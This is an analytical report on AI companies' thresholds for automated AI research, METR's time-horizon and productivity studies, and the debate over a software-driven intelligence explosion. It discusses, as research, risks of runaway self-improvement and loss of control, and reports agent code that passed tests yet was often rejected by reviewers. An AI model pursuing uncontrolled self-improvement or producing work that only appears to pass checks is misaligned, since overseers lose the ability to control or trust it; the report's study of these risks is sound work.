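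Changing the informal figure from 2 to 4 makes the two-year total four times as large. But a gain of 1,000 would still amount to roughly two years of progress with either figure, so the guess matters less than it seems to. The last row is a more serious problem. If algorithms improved 64-fold a year, which is extreme but inside the published interval, an ordinary year would be enough for a thousandfold gain.

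Anthropic defined the threshold as two years of average progress and gave 1,000 only as a rough estimate of that, so it could correct the number without changing the definition. It would still have to measure the current year's progress. When Anthropic schedules its tests, it counts post-training improvements in months, a measure that can't show whether those improvements are speeding up.

Another difficulty with the schedule is that tests become more frequent as progress speeds up. A fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a full round of tests. At 35-fold growth a year, that happens about every five months. If the pace of progress doubled, it would happen about every ten weeks, which is more often than under the three-month schedule Anthropic had just abandoned because it made teams test often at the expense of testing well.

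### Later evidence on the estimates

Later researchers have disagreed about how fast software improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 opinion piece by one of the people behind the earlier estimates, notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure of 3. The author guesses that all the software used in training improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Anthropic's combined figure of 8.4 is close to that guess, though perhaps partly by luck.

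The same article reports an objection from Parker Whitfill to one of the statistical models behind such estimates. The model assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false, and correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found higher rates, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for recent models, depending on how one averages the data. But these rates measure how quickly the cost of matching an existing ability falls. Companies that are catching up can train on the output of a stronger model, which a company at the frontier cannot do.

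Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Extending Ho and colleagues' estimate over about a decade implies that algorithms became some 22,000 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main innovations on small models and surveyed the literature for others, but all these innovations together explained a gain of less than 100 times.

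Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. At the scale of 2023 models, switching to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain, in logarithmic terms. The experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so this figure depends on extrapolating far beyond them.

If they are right, some of Anthropic's 2.8-fold yearly gain came from running a 2017 design with more and more computation. The 35-fold average could still be accurate, because computation and efficiency rose together. But doubling a company's progress through research alone, without larger training runs, would be harder than the footnote suggests.

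### A paper and a talk

Anthropic named no source in its changelog for the argument about rapid, unpredictable progress. But next to its table of thresholds, it linked to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues that *Science* published in 2024. The link almost certainly supports a sentence in the table warning that faster AI development could lead to "rapid and unpredictable advances in AI capabilities and associated risks". When Anthropic revised the table in March 2025, it removed the sentence and the link but kept its explanation of the weapons threshold.

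A link is the strongest kind of evidence, but this one supports only the general claim that faster research is risky. It doesn't explain the two tests or the decision to have a threshold. The people involved overlap here too, since Anca Dragan co-wrote the paper and also helped lead the work on Google DeepMind's framework.

A talk by Tom Davidson is a more promising source for the tests. He spoke at Anthropic in September 2023, the month the company published its first policy, and later posted a transcript as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. He argued that once AI could do all the research, software progress might become ten times faster. That could mean going from something like GPT-2 to almost GPT-4 in a year.

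He also explained to Anthropic's staff that the condition for runaway progress is r greater than 1. He thought the available image recognition data put r only slightly above 1.

Davidson advised AI companies to watch for three warning signs: faster software progress, AI systems that can do difficult AI research tasks by themselves, and large productivity gains among staff who use AI. He recommended having strong information security and outside oversight in place by the time these signs appeared. Thirteen months later, Anthropic adopted one test based on the pace of progress and another based on research tasks, and required stronger security for a model that passed either.

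Davidson also divided progress into computing power, more efficient training and post-training improvements, the same three parts as in Anthropic's footnote. He considered what would follow if post-training improvements mattered as much as more efficient training. Anthropic may have assumed that they do, since its unexplained figure of 3 for post-training improvements is close to its 2.8 for training efficiency, but nothing in the policy confirms it.

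This is the best evidence so far that the growth models influenced a company's threshold. Davidson's comments on the ARC Evals report showed only that he had contact with the people writing tests, whereas the transcript shows what he told Anthropic. It does not prove the influence, because Anthropic does not credit the talk and had other possible sources, including Google DeepMind's levels, which came out five months before its own. Anthropic said that conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped it choose its priorities.

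### One threshold becomes two

Anthropic split the research threshold in two in a revision that took effect on 31 March 2025. Automating an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and doubling the pace of progress became AI R&D-5. The numbers in the footnote stayed the same.

The split mainly concerned safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic had required protection against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers at either level, and expected to require more. It now required that protection for AI R&D-4, along with a written case about the model's own goals. For AI R&D-5, it required security that could stop a government from stealing the model, and expected to need another written case.

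It makes sense to give the more dangerous ability stricter safeguards, but the numbering assumes AI will replace a junior researcher before it doubles the pace of progress. If very good assistants doubled the pace first, Anthropic would suddenly need to defend against governments without having gone through the earlier stage.

Anthropic also removed the wording that said the first test would be judged by "performance on representative tasks". This let it use other evidence, such as staff opinions, but gave outsiders even less to check the result against.

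### OpenAI separates self-improvement from autonomy

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. The new version split the old "model autonomy" category into three parts and made only one of them, AI self-improvement, a "tracked category" with thresholds and required safeguards. The other two, replication and the ability to act for long periods without direction, became "research categories", which OpenAI would study further.

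OpenAI treated a hard-to-track acceleration as a distinct risk and said it used different tests for self-improvement. It considered its understanding of the threats from replication and long-range autonomy less mature. Like Anthropic, it had given research automation more weight and replication less, although it planned to make replication a tracked category once its work on the threat had advanced.

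A tracked category has to meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the ability to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat would cause harm on that scale.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
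5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Self-improvement fits these criteria less neatly than biological weapons do. Faster research does not kill anyone directly, and its harm would not be instantaneous, so the category depends on the claim that people could not undo the damage. OpenAI also describes a research category that includes abilities that pose no direct risk but could weaken its safeguards against other dangers, and self-improvement seems to fit that description. The best argument for tracking it anyway is that OpenAI also feared losing control of the AI system itself, so waiting to understand the threat better might mean acting too late.

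A model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI saw this as a sign that self-improvement might be starting to accelerate. Before a model reached the High level, OpenAI wanted to have made significant progress on the research and security it would need at the Critical level.

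OpenAI defined Critical as recursive self-improvement, meaning fully automated AI research, and gave two indicators of it. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The "lagging indicator" is a model that produces a new generation of models in one fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which at that speed would take about four weeks.

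This fixes a weakness of the 2023 version, in which a model could reach Critical by finding one way to double efficiency, however long it took. OpenAI gave no source for the factor of five. It said that outside research and other companies' updated frameworks had informed its approach, but did not connect them to this category.

OpenAI's fivefold pace is closer to Anthropic's doubling than it seems. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress. If the next nine months are normal, the year's total is 24 months, which is what Anthropic's test requires. However, OpenAI counts generations of its own models, while Anthropic counts the effective compute of the world's best model.

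The lagging indicator would also come very late. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI could have three generations of new models before it confirmed that the pace had lasted three months. Its policy was to halt development once it had confirmed this, until it had worked out adequate safeguards. To stop any earlier, it would have to rely on the leading indicator, for which it set no test.

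## 2024 to 2026: evaluators measure how well AI does AI research

To judge whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher or surpass human research scientists, evaluators have to identify what researchers do, turn it into tasks, and measure how well people do them. Epoch AI and METR did much of this work.

### What researchers thought evaluators should test

Owen published Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers in August 2024, three months after Google DeepMind set its research thresholds. Owen sorted the researchers' work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen then used the researchers' answers to judge how easily AI could take over particular tasks.

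| Task | Ease of automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Planning experiments in detail | Unclear | Researchers disagree about how formulaic it is |
| Writing prototype code | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving |
| Debugging | Easier | A fix is easy to check, and even simple ones save time |
| Organising training across many chips | Unclear | Much of the know-how is missing from training data |
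| Monitoring training runs | Easier | The work is often repetitive |
| Analysing results | Harder | Needs reliable reasoning in new situations |

The researchers, even senior ones, spent a great deal of their time coding and debugging and relatively little choosing a direction. AI could therefore do the work that fills most of their hours without replacing the judgement a project depends on.

Owen also showed the researchers two sample tests. In one, an AI agent had to replace part of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the result. In the other, it had to find a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight researchers thought that AI able to pass such tests would automate a significant part of AI research, and six doubted that AI would be able to pass them soon. One said the first test alone would cover 60 percent of their working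 time, while another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting months.

Five of the researchers would have preferred to measure how much more productive people become when they use AI. The two who expected the least from AI favored this most strongly, while the two who expected the most wanted to test agents working alone. Evaluators later tried both approaches and got quite different results.

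The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, paid for the study, according to Owen's summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). The evidence that the study influenced a company's threshold is weak. Anthropic adopted its research threshold two months later, but it had not commissioned this study and never named the commissioned reports that had informed its priorities. In a footnote, Owen traces the question of automating AI research to Turing's 1951 talk.

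### RE-Bench and the eight-hour limit

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024, a month after Anthropic's threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes it as seven difficult research engineering problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours of work. Human experts and AI agents attempt the same problems, and a program scores their solutions.

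The scores are continuous, but when METR needs a pass or fail result, it sets the passing score at the average for experts who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. Some of those experts therefore scored below the standard an agent must meet to pass.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that RE-Bench limits attempts by elapsed time, up to eight hours. In the 2024 results, agents did better than people when both had little time, but people did better when both had longer. Agents have an advantage at the start because they write code quickly, often in one go, and have to look up less. Extra hours mainly help someone who learns from failed attempts, and the agents of the time were bad at that. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a late 2023 version of GPT-4, mostly on tasks outside RE-Bench, and found that it kept repeating failed actions in 12. OpenAI's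 later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs, but it gave up too early in 16.

The 2024 scores are now out of date. By early 2026 the best models could complete about half of METR's software tasks at lengths well beyond eight hours of human work, so automatically scored eight-hour engineering problems no longer distinguish people from models as well as they did in 2024.

Other tests cover different parts of AI research. OpenAI's MLE-bench tests agents on machine learning competitions, and its PaperBench has them reproduce published research. *PostTrainBench* (2026) has an agent take a partly trained language model and improve it. All of these tests, like RE-Bench, give the agent a goal rather than having it choose one. They mostly test the engineering that Owen's interviewees expected AI to master first.

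### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score on one benchmark is hard to compare with a score on another, and models soon reach the top of most benchmarks. METR wanted a scale that could cover both GPT-2, which could barely do anything useful, and models that can program for hours. It chose the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated it in four steps:

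1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a financial program run 30 times faster on a graphics chip.
2. They paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from distorting it. For 21 tasks without timings, they used estimates.
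3. They had each model attempt each task about eight times.
4. They fitted a curve to predict the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the equation

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability and gives 50 percent at zero, so a model has an even chance of succeeding when t equals h. The number β (beta) measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

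GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a good example. METR first put its 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted at the time. Two points are enough to work out the rest of the curve:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89 percent |
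| 25 minutes | 80 percent |
| 1 hour | 66 percent |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50 percent |
| 8 hours | 26 percent |

The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 would fail a third of one-hour tasks but complete a quarter of eight-hour ones. The top of the table matters to a company that wants to hand over a day's work and trust the result, but a company worried about dangerous abilities should probably look at the bottom.

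The curve is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, though people often take it to be how long a model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task. On some repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who knew the code between 7 and 24 minutes.

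The idea behind the time horizon came from people trying to forecast advanced AI. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed judging AI by how long people take to do the same tasks, and mention similar ideas in earlier work by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. They also thank Karnofsky, who had coined the term PASTA, for substantial feedback. The people who built the replication tests were also in touch with the theorists.

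To explain why it measured research ability, METR (2025) also cited some economic models predicting that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months, and noted that AI developers had identified this as a key capability to monitor. The economists' argument and the company policies therefore had a documented influence on the tests, though this influence came too late to explain the first research thresholds.

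### The trend gets faster

The 50 percent horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over that period (207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240). The 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate.

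METR was more confident about the trend than about any single model's time horizon. If the tasks it chooses happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon goes up, but the time it takes the horizon to double hardly changes.

METR also tested whether the horizon was growing hyperbolically, as the growth models predict for runaway progress. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. However, o3 was well above the long-run trend, which already hinted at a faster pace.

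METR (2026) revised its estimates in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. It also more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The older models mostly came out worse, and the newer ones better:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
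| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

With the new tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. The models had not changed, and METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The revision shows how much the estimated pace depends on the choice of tasks, but recent progress was much faster than the seven-month trend on both sets.

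Hyperbolic growth would shrink the doubling time, but so would a one-time speedup around 2024, for example if companies had started training their models specifically to act as agents. Kwa and colleagues had named both agent training and automated AI research as likely to speed up the trend. The horizon can show that progress has sped up, but not which of these caused it.

### Models outgrow the tasks

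In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, but also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks left that the model failed, and it needs many such tasks to find the point where a model succeeds half the time.

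METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but affected older ones less. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

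The problem is worse for safety policies than for forecasting. A forecaster can wait for better data, but a company has to decide whether its newest model has reached a threshold, and the tests are least informative about that model.

METR's curve treats each doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid progress at those shorter lengths. Outside that range, the relationship was close to what METR had assumed, so the effect does not explain progress at longer lengths.

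Another possible flaw is that METR ignores people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, which supports METR's view that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the trend could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

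A different worry is that companies train for the kind of work METR tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most were cybersecurity exercises or machine learning engineering, which OpenAI had said it was targeting. This is a good reason to doubt that the horizon applies to work in general, but it's a weaker objection for AI research, because machine learning engineering is a large part of that job.

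### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses capability tests of public models to study the acceleration of AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

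Kwa and colleagues had used a working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two more doublings, or a little over seven months at that pace. The best models would reach the milestone around mid-2027, two years earlier than the central estimate in the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues had also calculated that 2027, or even late 2026, was plausible if the faster recent trend continued.

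METR also added tasks without a clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff, who design such tests for a living, considered none of them useful. In the other, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is especially relevant to the thresholds because designing tests is part of AI research.

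Owen's interviewees had expected this pattern. Companies can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good one. The results are evidence against AI fully automating research yet. They are weaker evidence against acceleration, since a company can hand most of the working hours to AI while its staff still choose the directions.

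The gap between METR's chart and everyday work may also be larger than the judgement tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR's 80 percent horizon with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. Its estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI ability rather than METR's measurements of those models, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. METR's horizon is still likely to be longer than the internal ones, because real work seldom comes with complete instructions and an automatic score.

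### Code that passes the tests

METR had been checking for some time whether automatic scores exaggerate what agents can do. In August 2025, it gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects (METR, 2025). The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable without changes, because it lacked its own tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

A larger study in March 2026 used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source software and a program checks whether the fixes pass the project's tests. According to The Decoder, four experienced developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI. METR (2026) found that they would have rejected about half of the contributions that had passed the tests.

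Reviewers sometimes reject good human-written code too, so METR had them review human contributions and adjusted for how often they rejected those. After this adjustment, about half of the AI contributions that had passed the tests were still rejected. According to daily.dev's summary, some had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem properly.

A human developer whose contribution is rejected can read the comments and try again, but the agents could not, so METR did not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents also dated from between mid-2024 and late 2025. The study is better evidence about the benchmark than about the agents, and it suggests roughly halving such scores before using them to estimate how much work AI can take over.

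Newer models still have trouble producing finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two best on Epoch AI's general index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Whether AI makes people faster

METR also tried the approach that most of Owen's interviewees had preferred. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI use on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them faster.

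The trial's result can be consistent with models already doing tasks of an hour or more, because METR's horizons compare AI with people who are new to a piece of software, and the developers in the trial knew theirs very well. A model that beats a freelancer may be little help to someone who could make the same repair in ten minutes, particularly if that person then has to tidy up the model's code. The trial was therefore a poor guide to how AI would affect beginners, and it provided little evidence about later models.

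METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18 percent for developers who had taken part in the first trial, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

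More seriously, many developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not work without it, so the people and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out of the experiment. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it as calling its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. The problem is likely to get worse, since better tools make it harder to find developers willing to work without them.

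Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The reported gain in the value of that work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, which may be because people spend some of the time saved on tasks that were not worth doing before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

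Evaluators have also tried to infer productivity from what developers produce. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, made between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that the models estimated would take such an engineer more than 24 hours. The method depends on AI models to judge the effort, and it counts only code, which is one part of research.

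Kwa (2026) tried to allow for that. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The condition about quality is demanding, given what the merge study found about earlier agents. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

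METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study from late November that addressed the missing control group by randomly assigning every participant an AI model. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Anthropic's newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

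This is closer to AI research than the earlier trials were, and nobody had to work without AI. However, the result compares one model with another, so it does not show how much either helps. The task also had a single number to improve, and AI is strongest at that kind of work.

### From measurements to company decisions

The companies mostly set their thresholds before METR published its measurements. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had research thresholds before RE-Bench appeared, and OpenAI set its own only a month after the first time horizon results. The measurements are more likely to have affected how companies applied the thresholds than their decisions to adopt them.

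OpenAI was using some of METR's tasks before RE-Bench, according to its GPT-4o system card. METR later took on a larger role, assessing GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released them and reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, 2025). In the GPT-5 assessment, METR asked whether that model or its near successors could cause a catastrophic loss of control. This question is broader than whether a model has reached OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, so the assessment shows that OpenAI used METR's evidence, but not that the evidence determined whether GPT-5 had reached that level.

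Anthropic's October 2024 policy set an easier test to apply, because the company could rule out the research threshold for any model that had not reached the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks. On METR's original estimate, GPT-5 had roughly an even chance of completing a two-hour task and a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, had a better than even chance of completing tasks of either length.

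Anthropic's checkpoint did not specify a 50 percent success rate or METR's tasks, so it does not exactly match METR's measure. But once a model can do most day-long programming tasks, a company can no longer argue that the model is too weak to speed up research. The company needs evidence about the pace of research itself, which METR later looked for in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

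## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over whether software progress alone could run away

Davidson's 2023 model put r for software slightly above 1, the level at which fully automated research starts to speed itself up, but the figure rested partly on guesses. In March 2025 he and Daniel Eth returned to the question for Forethought. They supposed that AI could replace every remote worker in AI research, and that the world's computer hardware then stopped growing and improving. They did not expect hardware to stop, but assumed it to examine whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. If it could, slow chip factories would give people no protection, and rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute would soon be out of date.

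### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Training a leading model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that anyone able to train such a model in 2025 could use the same computers to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this number would rise to many millions within a few years. The first AI systems doing research might be slow. If they needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But more efficient software would soon make up for their slowness. As a rough guess, the extra labour might cut the time software efficiency takes to double from six months to one or two.

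Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2026. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. In METR's RE-Bench tests, agents used about 500,000 tokens on a task that could take up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the per-task figure is wrong by a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than current models.

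What happens after the initial jump depends on r. Eth and Davidson worked through two cases in which the first doubling of software takes a month:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 35 percent longer | 37 percent shorter |
| First five doublings, in days | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |
| Time until software is 32 times better | 300 days | 73 days |

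To find out which case is more realistic, Eth and Davidson used Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The central estimate of r was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They considered image recognition the most relevant, and its range was 0.8 to 2.4.

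They then thought r might be up to twice as high because the estimate left out improvements such as fine-tuning, and perhaps twice as high again because it left out new abilities, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which would not be true on fixed hardware, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could change r by more than the difference between 1.4 and 1. The data make an explosion plausible but don't show that it is likely. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software could sustain the acceleration by itself at about 50 percent. It puts the chance at 65 percent for the feedback loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80 percent for the one in which AI improves chip production.

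### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues list four things that could stop a software explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time no matter who does them.

The main evidence on diminishing returns comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for Epoch AI in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1.

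Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This works if the number of other contributors, including company staff who publish nothing, grew at the same rate. If the true workforce grew twice as fast as the number of authors, r would be half as large. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including these would raise r.

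Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out how quickly progress could speed up:

1. The averages for the three subfields are 1.40 for λ (how well researchers work in parallel) and 1.01 for β (how quickly ideas get harder to find).
2. Each time software doubles, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long.
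3. The pace is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the current rate for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months.

At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. In the equation, software becomes infinitely good less than two months after progress reaches that pace, so the tenfold speed-up comes shortly before the point where the model must fail.

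The value of λ is suspicious. If it is above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, while growth models usually assume that researchers duplicate work and get in one another's way. If λ and β were both half as large, r would stay the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about two years and eight months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related objection that millions of AI researchers may not be able to divide up the work. Chan and colleagues accept that some problems have to be solved in sequence, and that economists have tested these models only on growth of a few percent a year.

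In another respect the projection is conservative, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the effect of suddenly adding millions of AI researchers. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, a further tenfold speed-up would take less than four months. However, the projection also leaves out the other three obstacles.

Senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote the paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so the argument has support inside the companies. But Eth and Davidson also co-wrote it, so it is not independent support for their earlier case.

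### Whether experiments have to grow

Eth and Davidson gave several answers to the objection about computing power. Better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI showed when it forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or concentrate on work that needs little computing power.

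The first answer fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. Better software gets more out of the computing power used for experiments, but it does the same for the biggest training run. On fixed hardware, the company could therefore run no more of these large experiments than before, however much its software improved.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the dispute with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations, one for each company and year, to compare the price and quantity of labour with those of computing power and estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a huge supply of AI researchers can make up for a lack of computing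 power. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually have too little computing power to work with.

They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. The first measured computing power in arithmetic operations. The price of an operation fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought so much more computing power that staff took up a smaller share of their research budgets, as one would expect if computers can replace people. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

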